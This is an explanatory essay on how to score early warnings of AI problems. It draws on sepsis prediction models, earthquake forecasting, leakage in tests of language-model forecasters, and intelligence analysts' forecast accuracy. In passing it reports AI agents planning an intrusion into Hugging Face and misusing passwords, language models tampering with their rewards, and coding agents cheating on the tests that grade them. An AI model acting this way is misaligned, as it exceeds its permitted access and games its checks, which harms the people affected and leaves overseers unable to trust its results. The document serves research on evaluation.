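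A laboratory demonstration is better evidence, but it shows only that a system can behave in some way, not how often systems do so in ordinary use. Someone who warns after the demonstration that the behaviour will appear in commercial products may still be early. The date of a demonstration is also uncertain, because the researchers know the result before anyone else can read it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, uses a median of 180 days between submission and publication. A warning issued during those six months would come after the researchers knew the result but before most readers did.

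A company can also know about a problem long before the public does. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents were planning the intrusion about ten weeks before the public heard of it. The disclosure date is a reasonable standard when someone claims to have warned the public or a government, but it is too lenient when they claim to have seen something the developer had missed.

Label leakage can occur here too. Suppose a developer's engineers notice in March that an agent is misusing passwords, and the developer asks an outside evaluator to test for it. The evaluator publishes a warning in May, and the public learns of an incident in July. The warning came two months early if it is scored against the public date. But the evaluator ran the test because the engineers were already suspicious, just as a doctor orders a blood culture because they already suspect an infection. The warning may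 have been valuable to everyone outside the company, but it is not evidence that the evaluator can find problems before developers do.

### Did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" give early warning of reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* is when an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. The paper listed reward hacking as one of five practical safety problems and proposed remedies and experiments. People in the field have since studied the problem for a decade. The paper was therefore a warning in the sense used here, but it is harder to say whether it was an early one.

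Amodei and colleagues cited earlier examples of the behaviour. In a 2002 paper, an automatically evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. They also cited advertising systems that amplified their own early results, and wrote that learning agents of the time "already do discover and exploit bugs in their environments", such as video game glitches. If the warning was that AI systems can exploit flaws in their objectives, it came at least 14 years after the problem was evident.

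But the paper also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. It suggested that a reward function learned from data might be exploited, and that sufficiently capable agents could tamper with whatever calculates their reward. Two later reviews of the field help to date the evidence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites work from 2020 in which language models trained on human feedback wrote text that their learned reward function scored highly but human raters scored badly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found reward hacking grows as systems optimize harder, a 2024 experiment in which language models tampered with their rewards, and a 2025 benchmark that measures cheating by coding agents.

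| What the 2016 paper is taken to have warned of | Evident by | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Systems exploit flaws in their objectives | 2002 | −14 years at best |
| Systems exploit reward functions learned from data | 2020 | 4 years at most |
| The problem grows as systems become more capable | 2022 | 6 years at most |
| Systems tamper with the calculation of their reward | 2024, in a laboratory | 8 years at most |
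| Coding agents cheat on the tests that grade them | 2025, in a laboratory | 9 years at most |

The longest lead times are the least convincing. The 2016 paper does not mention coding agents that cheat on tests, so crediting it with a nine-year lead treats a general worry as a specific prediction. Tampering matches the paper's text more closely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes tampering, in which the agent interferes with the reward process itself, from ordinary reward gaming, in which it exploits a badly chosen reward. However, the 2016 paper cites earlier work on tampering, including a demonstration in a model environment, and the 2024 experiment used artificial conditions.

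The claim about growth is the best candidate for an early warning because it was not yet established in 2016, could have turned out false, and mattered to anyone planning to build more capable systems. Amodei and colleagues also anticipated the objection that the known cases were unrelated mistakes by individual designers, and answered that the cases had general causes, such as objectives that measure the designer's goal imperfectly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) later gave mathematical support for the general view. Skalse, Howe and colleagues called a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true reward. They proved that, across all possible ways of behaving, including randomized ones, this can hold only if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives the system nothing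 to aim for. The proof shows what is possible, not how often real systems go wrong.

The paper can fairly be scored as late on the existence of reward hacking and up to six years early on its growth. The second score deserves some caution because the paper gave no probability or deadline, so the claim could never have been counted as a false alarm. The claim about growth is also easy to pick out now that the evidence has arrived, whereas a scorer in June 2016 might have chosen a different sentence or one of the paper's other four problems.

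### Problems that nobody had measured

The dates used so far for when a problem became evident depend on somebody having looked for it. If nobody tests for a dangerous ability, it can develop for a year and then seem to appear suddenly, and every warning issued during that year will look early.

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated how this can happen even when evaluators do run tests. The simulation assumes that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months, a trend the evaluation group METR estimated. It also assumes that a task costs about twice as much to run if it takes a human twice as long. Evaluators want to know when AI systems can complete tasks that take a person about two weeks. When money is short, they drop the hardest tasks first.

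Bova compared two ways of tracking progress. The first adds up the share of tasks solved at each level of difficulty, weighting harder tasks more, and raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed threshold. Without the hardest tasks, fewer points are available, so a system can have the dangerous ability and still score below the threshold. Unless the budget was close to full, this method detected the ability late, and as the budget shrank, it became more likely to miss the ability entirely. The second method, which METR uses, fits a curve relating success to task length to estimate the length at which a system succeeds half the time. It showed no such delay, even on a much smaller budget.

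The second method succeeds partly because the simulated systems follow the same kind of curve that the method fits, and real systems may not. Bova also measures the delay only in simulations where the evaluators eventually notice, which leaves out the worst cases. Still, the mechanism is plausible and does not require anyone to hide anything.

The evident date is when a competent observer could have seen the problem, which may be earlier than when someone did. Suppose a company releases a model in January and researchers first test it for some dangerous ability in September. If the test finds the ability and the model has not changed, it had the ability in January. Whether the problem was evident in January depends on whether a suitable test existed then and whether a competent observer had the resources to run it. If so, a warning issued in June was late, even though it came three months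 before the published result. If researchers had to invent the test first, September is a fairer date.

### Choosing the date

The scorer should begin by stating whose knowledge counts, what those people could read and which tests they could run. The statement should come before anyone works out a score. (How to write such rules into the original warning is a separate matter.)

People with no stake in the result should then set the date, using only records that existed at the time, like the panel described in the previous section. Yang and colleagues describe safeguards for reviews of hospital patients that would also work well here. Either reviewers decide whether the problem was recognizable at a given time and commit to that answer before seeing later records, or different reviewers judge different dates. The organizers include cases where nothing went wrong afterwards, so that reviewers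 can't infer the outcome from being given a file. For AI warnings, the organizers would also have to remove the warning itself from the files.

The reviewers' judgments produce an interval instead of an exact date. Suppose they say that password misuse by AI agents was not yet evident on 31 March but was by 30 June. A warning from 1 February was timely, with a lead time of between 58 and 149 days. A warning from 1 August was late. One from 15 May might have been either, and the scorer should report it as unclear. The scorer should also publish any disagreement among the reviewers. Close agreement would show that others could repeat the judgment, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it would not show that the reviewers were using the right test.

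Finally, the scorer should report the result under several evident dates, as Kamran and colleagues did. The body in the first section's example warned of 8 of the 10 problems that occurred, 6 of them in time. Suppose that score used the dates of public disclosure. The other dates might give something like this:

| Evident date used | Timely hits | Late warnings | Misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
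| Disclosed to the public | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Seen inside a company | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% |
| Shown in a laboratory | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% |

The definition of a problem can also affect the score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model against three standard definitions, which differ both in when sepsis starts and in which patients have it. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions.

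Some dates will be missing, especially those known only to companies. Wong and colleagues handled a similar gap by using the time of diagnosis when they found no earlier sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Doing the same with AI problems would inflate the score of the body being assessed, because the public date would replace an earlier one that the company never released. Listing those problems separately would be better. A body that scored 60% against the public dates and 10% against the laboratory dates may still have done useful work by telling legislators what specialists already knew, but it would have little ground for claiming to spot problems before they do.

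## Why do warning systems that look good on past cases fail on new ones?

A scorer who sets every evident date correctly can still overrate a warning method if the method's designers knew how the test cases turned out. *Retrospective validation* tests a method on cases whose outcomes already exist, while *prospective validation* fixes the method and tests it on cases whose outcomes do not yet exist. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how the two compare, because many use models to predict which patients will become seriously ill, and researchers have checked several of those models.

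### Four kinds of test

| Test | What happens | Error it removes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Developers hold back some of their own cases and test the model on them | Mistaking chance patterns in the other cases for real ones | Whether the model works in other places |
| External validation | Researchers try the unchanged model on patients from another hospital or period | Relying on the quirks of one hospital or period | Whether the data would have arrived in time |
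| Silent prospective run | The model scores current patients, but staff do not see the scores | Using data that did not exist at the time, or adjusting the model to fit known outcomes | Whether alerts help patients |
| Trial of effect | Some staff see the alerts and others do not, ideally by random assignment | Mistaking accurate alerts for useful ones | Whether the benefit would appear elsewhere |

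External validation is easy to confuse with prospective validation. Testing a model on patients from a hospital that played no part in its development is external validation, but the test is still retrospective if it uses records from years ago. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026), a review, adds that a silent run shows whether inputs arrive reliably and whether staff could cope with the number of alerts.

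*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that looked for blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on new patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. Hospitals do not yet agree on how to run silent trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance for them.

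### An external test on past patients

The sepsis model from the previous section did badly in an external test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while its developer, Epic, had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

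The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Of these, 843 were sepsis cases, a precision of 12%, and the model missed another 1,709. In only 183 of the 843 had the patient not received antibiotics promptly, and those were the cases where an alert was most likely to give staff new information. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

This external test used a retrospective cohort. It shows that the model worked poorly for those patients, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses between past and future cases. Part of the gap also came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team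 used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently.

### A prospective test of a fixed model

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) directly measured how much worse a model performed on new cases than on past ones. Their model predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that infects the gut, while in hospital. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, tested it on patients from 2019–20, and then ran it daily on new patients from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing clinicians the scores. Afterwards they extracted the new patients' data again, this time from a research database with later, fuller versions of the records.

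| | Past patients, 2019–20 | New patients, data as they arrived | New patients, data extracted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 25,341 | 26,864 | 26,864 |
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.767 | 0.783 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

The AUROC fell by only 0.011, which is within the margin of error. With the later data, the model ranked the new patients slightly better than the old ones, so changes in patients and care do not explain the fall. The 0.016 difference between the last two columns comes from the data available on the day, although it too could be chance. Most of the decline in the Brier score, by contrast, came from changes between the two years.

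Both Brier scores are poor for such a rare infection. Giving every patient a 0.7% chance, the actual rate in 2020–21, would have scored about 0.007. The model's predictions were useful for ranking patients but not as probabilities.

The small gap in AUROC suggests that a strict retrospective test may predict future performance well. Ötles and colleagues trained the model on earlier years and chose its alert threshold using 2018–19 data, so the test year's outcomes were unlikely to have influenced either. But they tested only one model at one hospital, and the kidney model shows that the drop can be much larger.

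### The newer sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues ran it on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States in 2024, without showing staff the alerts. Under the definition of sepsis used to train it, the AUROC was 0.89, slightly above Epic's own 0.84 to 0.88. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of four health systems, where staff saw the alerts, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The newer version has therefore largely held up on new patients, and Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may be the reason.

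Even so, most of its alerts are false alarms. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, Dutta and colleagues found that the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits. Its precision was 11.4%, so staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The median lead time was 3.4 hours, but a quarter of the correct warnings came less than an hour ahead. They cite evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality, so the lead time could matter.

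Neither study shows whether patients do better when staff see the alerts. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compares 86,884 hospital stays before clinicians at one health system could see the scores with 14,254 stays afterwards. In the later period, mortality was 1.21% and antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with the 1.82% and 47.0% expected without the model.

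These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so anything else that changed at the hospitals in late 2024 could have contributed. The expected figures also come from models trained on earlier patients, and those models can be wrong about new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, the evidence that AI sepsis alerts reduce deaths also came from non-randomized studies. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* of a simpler electronic alert sets out a stronger design, in which all 45 wards begin with the alert hidden and groups of five switch to a visible alert in random order.

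### Where the gap comes from

*Overfitting* happens when a method relies on coincidences in the cases used to build it. Suppose analysts study ten past AI releases, looking for a sign that separates those that led to a serious incident from those that did not. A yes-or-no sign no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes. If the analysts try 1,000 such signs, there is a 62% chance that at least one fits perfectly, and it will be right about half the time on the next ten releases. An analyst can make the same mistake by hand, by rereading incident reports and keeping only the signs that fit. Testing the method on cases that weren't used to design it exposes the problem, unless the analysts keep adjusting the method until it passes.

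A method can also learn a pattern that stops holding when the population changes. The infants in the silent trial differed from those whose data trained the kidney model. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the original sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. AI systems change faster than hospital patients do, so warning signs drawn from chatbot failures in 2024 may be of little use for predicting failures in agents that run for days on their own in 2026.

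Records also change after the event. At Ötles and colleagues' hospital, staff altered the start and end dates of medications as treatment plans changed, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live data and the later version, though only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. Financial records also change. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. Anyone who tests a fraud detector on those databases gives it numbers that investors did not have at the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for strictly reconstructing the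 data as they stood at the time. For AI incidents, that means using the documentation a developer published before the incident, since the current version may include what the developer learned afterwards.

Even a sound score can mislead if its users choose the alarm threshold after seeing the results. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. Dutta and colleagues found their best threshold on the same visits they used to measure its performance. This has little effect on measured performance with almost 200,000 visits, but would have a large effect with a dozen AI incidents. A safety body that lowers its threshold until every known incident counts as flagged will always report 100% sensitivity.

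Finally, someone chooses which model and result to report. If twenty teams build worthless models and only the luckiest publishes, readers will see one impressive result. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit this. In 2023, a forecaster who thinks the next US presidential election is a toss-up could assume one winner and answer every question about 2025 politics accordingly. The forecasts would have a 50% chance of being far better than any honest forecaster could expect, and would otherwise be very poor. If two forecasters did this and assumed different winners, one of them would be certain to get the impressive result.

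The choice of measure can have a similar effect with a single model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalizations. The model's AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 using every score. Results also depend on which patients are excluded. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues followed the developer's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. That removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases counted as misses, sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 42%.

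### Earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have a system that prevents most of these errors. Through the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international programme, they submit their forecasting models before the test period begins. A typical forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes for each map cell and magnitude range. A testing centre then compares the forecasts with the earthquakes that follow. In a forerunner of CSEP, several teams submitted five-year forecasts for California before the test period began in January 2006.

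All the teams forecast earthquakes for the same region and magnitudes, and the organizers choose the scoring tests beforehand, so nobody can redefine success after a large earthquake. Models that do badly stay in the comparison. But large earthquakes are rare and often come in clusters, so even five years may provide few independent tests.

### Language models that may already know the answer

Researchers who study how well language models forecast rarely want to wait for outcomes. They usually ask a model about past events as if those events had not yet happened, and Paleka and colleagues show several ways the answers can leak to the model.

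One reason is how the test questions are chosen. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A test in 2025 can include that question only because the answer is already "no", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different flaw, because the news seldom covers things that didn't happen. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

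Search tools also leak later information into results limited to earlier dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

The model may also have read about the outcome in training. Testers usually check whether it does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They gave five leading models only questions that were settled after their cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers, and four still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Models legitimately know more about the months around their cutoff, which can produce the same pattern as having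 seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie proved that testers cannot distinguish the two using only forecasts and outcomes. Testers also need an outside reference, such as a similar model that could not have seen the answers.

Even a small leak of outcomes into a model's training data can greatly improve its score on past cases. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If a faint trace of the outcome in the training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. The Brier score squares the forecast's error, so halving the error cuts the score by three-quarters.

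Zhang and Stadie confirmed that leaks inflate scores. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy's advantage on the Brier score grew from about 0.01 when one document gave the answer to 0.063 when 64 did. Among commercial models, they found a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5 around its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five others that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious, although their tests could have missed small leaks.

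### When a method "would have flagged" past incidents

Suppose a safety body publishes a 20-item checklist for judging new AI releases in late 2026 and shows that it would have flagged 11 of the 12 most serious incidents of the past two years. This is evidence that the checklist covers the kinds of failure that have occurred so far. If it had flagged only 3, the body would have had good reason to abandon it.

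This test covers only incidents, so it cannot measure false alarms. The body can measure them now by also applying the checklist to releases that caused no trouble. If there were 200 of these and the checklist flagged 60, only 11 of its 71 flags would be for releases that went wrong, a precision of 15%. The people filling in the checklist should not know which releases went wrong.

The body could also set aside the latest incidents for testing. If it had finished the checklist in March 2026, the Hugging Face break-in that July would be a fair test, provided the body also reported how the checklist did on every other incident since March.

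Only cases that nobody has seen yet can show whether the checklist catches a kind of failure its designers had not heard of, and whether outsiders can get the information it requires before an incident instead of from the report that follows. They also show whether the body would issue the warning at all. Applying a checklist to past cases always produces an answer, but a real organization may hesitate, disagree or run out of staff. Ötles and colleagues' prospective system failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and no test on stored records would have included that kind of failure.

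In a silent run for AI, a warning body would score every major release for a year with a fixed checklist and threshold, keep the scores from developers, and compare them with what happened. This is harder to justify than in a hospital, where patients still get normal care from doctors watching for the same illness. A body that saw signs of serious danger could hardly withhold them for an experiment. It could withhold only its scores for low-stakes problems, or issue its warnings and accept that they may change the outcome, which would make them harder to score.

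A year may also be too short to measure sensitivity. If 4 of 200 releases led to serious incidents and the checklist flagged 3 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. The false alarm rate would be much more precise. If the checklist flagged 60 of the 196 harmless releases, the interval would be about 25% to 37%. Developers would know within a year whether the checklist raised too many alarms to act on, but finding out what share of serious incidents it missed could take many more years.

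## What has intelligence analysis learned from scoring its forecasts?

Intelligence agencies have had to account for missed warnings since long before AI safety bodies existed. For most of that time, they and their critics reviewed failures one by one and usually concluded that somebody had missed the signs. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. People argued for decades over whether commanders in the Pacific had been criminally negligent or the president had plotted to let the attack happen. Both sides assumed that the warning had been plain to anyone who looked.

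### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor*, the American strategist Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) found that before the attack, officials had evidence pointing to it (signals) but much more evidence pointing elsewhere (noise). *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) recounts her finding that reports which later looked like unmistakable warnings were at the time "not merely ambiguous but occasionally inconsistent with such an attack". The attack showed which reports had mattered, much as knowing the ending changed which facts seemed relevant to Fischhoff's students.

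An archive search after a disaster will nearly always turn up a true signal, but finding one is weak evidence that anybody could have acted on it. Agreeing beforehand on what would count as a clear signal is much harder. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting at which American officers tried to define an "unambiguous warning" of war. They argued for more than 90 minutes and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

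Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reorganization can prevent every failure, because the evidence is ambiguous and the usual remedies create new problems. An agency that always plans for the worst case, for instance, will raise more false alarms. Betts put much of the blame on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. In one of his examples, Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, Elazar, lost credibility. He could not persuade his colleagues before the attack that came in October.

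If some failures are unavoidable, a single failure is weak evidence of an agency's quality. The CIA's review of *Enemies of Intelligence*, a later book by Betts, therefore warns against a "zero defects" standard. But an agency could use the same argument to excuse any failure. Distinguishing bad luck from poor work requires counting successes, failures and false alarms over many forecasts, which few intelligence organizations have done.

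### A Canadian unit that kept score

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts from internal reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities, from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months, and a 9 in 10 chance that distrust would keep a country and a group from forming a stronger alliance.

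The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The rest explained events or predicted what would follow if something else happened. Of the unconditional forecasts, 1,943 had numerical probabilities, and 1,562 of those had a clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes dropped 48 of these because teams had written them or some data were missing, which left 1,514.

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes" and any other as a "no", they were right 94% of the time. Their AUROC was 0.940, which means they nearly always gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Senior analysts had a higher AUROC than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909). The mean Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%.

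### Taking the Brier score apart

A Brier score depends on how predictable the questions are as well as on the forecaster's skill. Mandel and Barnes separated the two by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

*Variance* measures the uncertainty in the questions themselves. If a share *b* of the events happen, variance equals *b* × (1 − *b*), which is also the score a forecaster would get by answering every question with the base rate, *b*. The Canadian figure was 0.240, so either about 40% or about 60% of the forecast events happened.

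The scorer calculates the other two parts by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability. For discrimination, the scorer takes the difference between how often each group's events happened and the overall base rate, squares it, and averages the results across all forecasts. A high figure means that events happened much more often in some groups than in others, so the analysts had separated likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error is the same kind of average, but uses the difference between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened.

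For the Canadian analysts, the sum is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Their discrimination removed 76% of the initial uncertainty (0.182 out of 0.240), and their imperfect calibration added 0.016 back.

The table compares them with the two imaginary bodies from the first section and with a British official from a story that Betts repeats. The official, who served from 1903 to 1950, supposedly denied every year that war was coming and boasted that he "was only wrong twice". His row counts each of those 48 yearly denials as a forecast of a 0% chance of war.

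| Forecaster | Variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Imaginary body that gave 30% or 5% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Imaginary rival that always gave 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| British official who always denied war | 0.040 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 |

The official has the best Brier score and was right 96% of the time, but his forecasts were useless as warnings. He scores well because world wars are rare. The first imaginary body's Brier score is nearly as good as the Canadians', although its discrimination removed only 11% of the uncertainty. An AI safety body that publishes a Brier score without the variance tells readers very little about its skill.

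### Too little confidence

The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. The outcome they thought more likely happened, on average, 7.6 percentage points more often than their probabilities implied. They gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, so the underconfidence did not come from overusing the middle of the scale. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their work to sceptical managers and officials learn to avoid overstatement.

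A scorer can correct a steady bias of this kind afterwards. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability *f* with

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

When *a* is above 1, the formula pushes every forecast away from 50%. They found that 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes about 92% (odds of 11 to 1). The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, and calibration error fell from 0.016 to 0.0018. The formula keeps the same forecasts grouped together, so discrimination does not change, and the Brier score would improve to about 0.060.

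Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so the correction might work less well on new ones. They advise other organizations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts. A warning body has another reason to be careful, because when they rounded the corrected values to the unit's nine-point scale, every 10% became 0%. This improved the average score, but it would turn a warning of a small chance of war into a statement that war would not happen.

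### What the scores leave out

About 20% of the numeric forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too loose. To see whether leaving these out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were, Mandel and Barnes added them back, counting an event that had partly happened as 0.75, one that had mostly not happened as 0.25 and an unknown outcome as 0.5. The Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090. Another 16% of unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might". Treating each of those as a 50% forecast gave a score of 0.097.

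Both scores are still good, so the exclusions probably do not explain the main result. But the first check penalizes confident mistakes lightly when the outcome is unclear. A forecast of 100% loses 1 point if the event clearly did not happen but only 0.25 if the outcome counts as unknown, so the check would understate the analysts' worst errors if those were concentrated among the unclear cases.

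Deciding whether the forecasts came true also took judgment. Two experts from outside the division coded the outcomes after the fact, mostly working on separate sets. On 50 forecasts that both coded, they agreed 90% of the time. They disagreed on about five, or 10%, which is more than the 6% of forecasts that the study counted as wrong. Some of those disagreements may have concerned unclear cases that the main analysis left out, but they still make the 94% accuracy rate less certain than it looks.

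In a commentary, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) asked how hard the questions had been. Tetlock's earlier research had found that political experts were overconfident and that even the best explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. But many of those experts were forecasting five years ahead or more, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, so the analysts were nearly certain and right. Tetlock and Mellers compared this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, rather than in St. Louis. Their own team had won a large forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and its best groups achieved similar scores over similar periods.

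The study's experts rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the outcomes were known, when hindsight could make a question seem easier than it had been. Tetlock and Mellers also ask what the questions were harder than. They imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by some date. If no clash occurs, a rater may call the question easy, even if one nervous junior officer could have started one.

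Their other objection matters more for safety warnings. The Brier score penalizes a forecast equally for being too low or too high by the same amount, although missing a war is usually far worse than expecting one that does not come. They write that nobody would praise analysts whose only wrong forecast was about World War III. If one of the 1,514 forecasts had given a major war a 10% chance, and the war had broken out, the mean Brier score would have risen only from 0.0740 to about 0.0745. A good average score on routine questions is evidence of skill on those questions, but it can hide the failure that people care about most.

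### When words stand in for numbers

The Canadian unit removed the numbers from the reports it sent to officials. Mandel explains in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the numbers still helped analysts remember what their own words were supposed to mean. "Very unlikely" meant 10%, for example, and "almost certain" meant 90%, but readers without this key had to guess the probabilities.

Such guesses can go badly wrong. *Value of Precision* (2017) reports that in 1961 American military planners put the chance of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at about 30%. In the written version for President Kennedy, Brigadier General David Gray said the plan had "a fair chance of success". Gray said he had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Gray later believed that his wording had helped to cause a strategic blunder.

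Some verbal forecasts are too vague to score, even with a key for translating words into numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts that used only words. They could translate 2,013 into numbers, and these again showed very good discrimination and calibration, with some underconfidence. The other 1,609, or 44%, were too imprecise to translate. When Mandel and Barnes treated all of those as 50%, the whole set still did much better than several guessing strategies. That result reflects well on the analysts, but policymakers would have learned little from the imprecise forecasts.

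They also looked for signs that easy topics explained the good results. The reports' headline judgments were as accurate as the rest, and the most certain forecasts, which should have been the easiest, were worse than the others at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. These findings make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out, because both tests compare the unit's questions only with one another, and nobody outside the unit tried to answer the same questions.

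In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and reanalysed the data. Forecasts were accurate whether or not analysts had assigned numbers to them, provided the scorer translated the words into numbers as the analysts intended. When readers interpreted the words themselves, accuracy fell substantially. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies include numbers in their reports.

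### Did a prediction market beat the reports?

The same problem lies behind a dispute over American intelligence. US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network, where people used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in possible answers to a question. The price of each answer's shares served as the group's probability for that answer. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 well-regarded written reports.

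The reports rarely gave numbers, so Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from them and recruited five experienced analysts as readers. Each reader first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The market's probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the outcome (0 or 1), while the probabilities readers inferred from the reports were 0.416 away. The researchers concluded that the market was more accurate.

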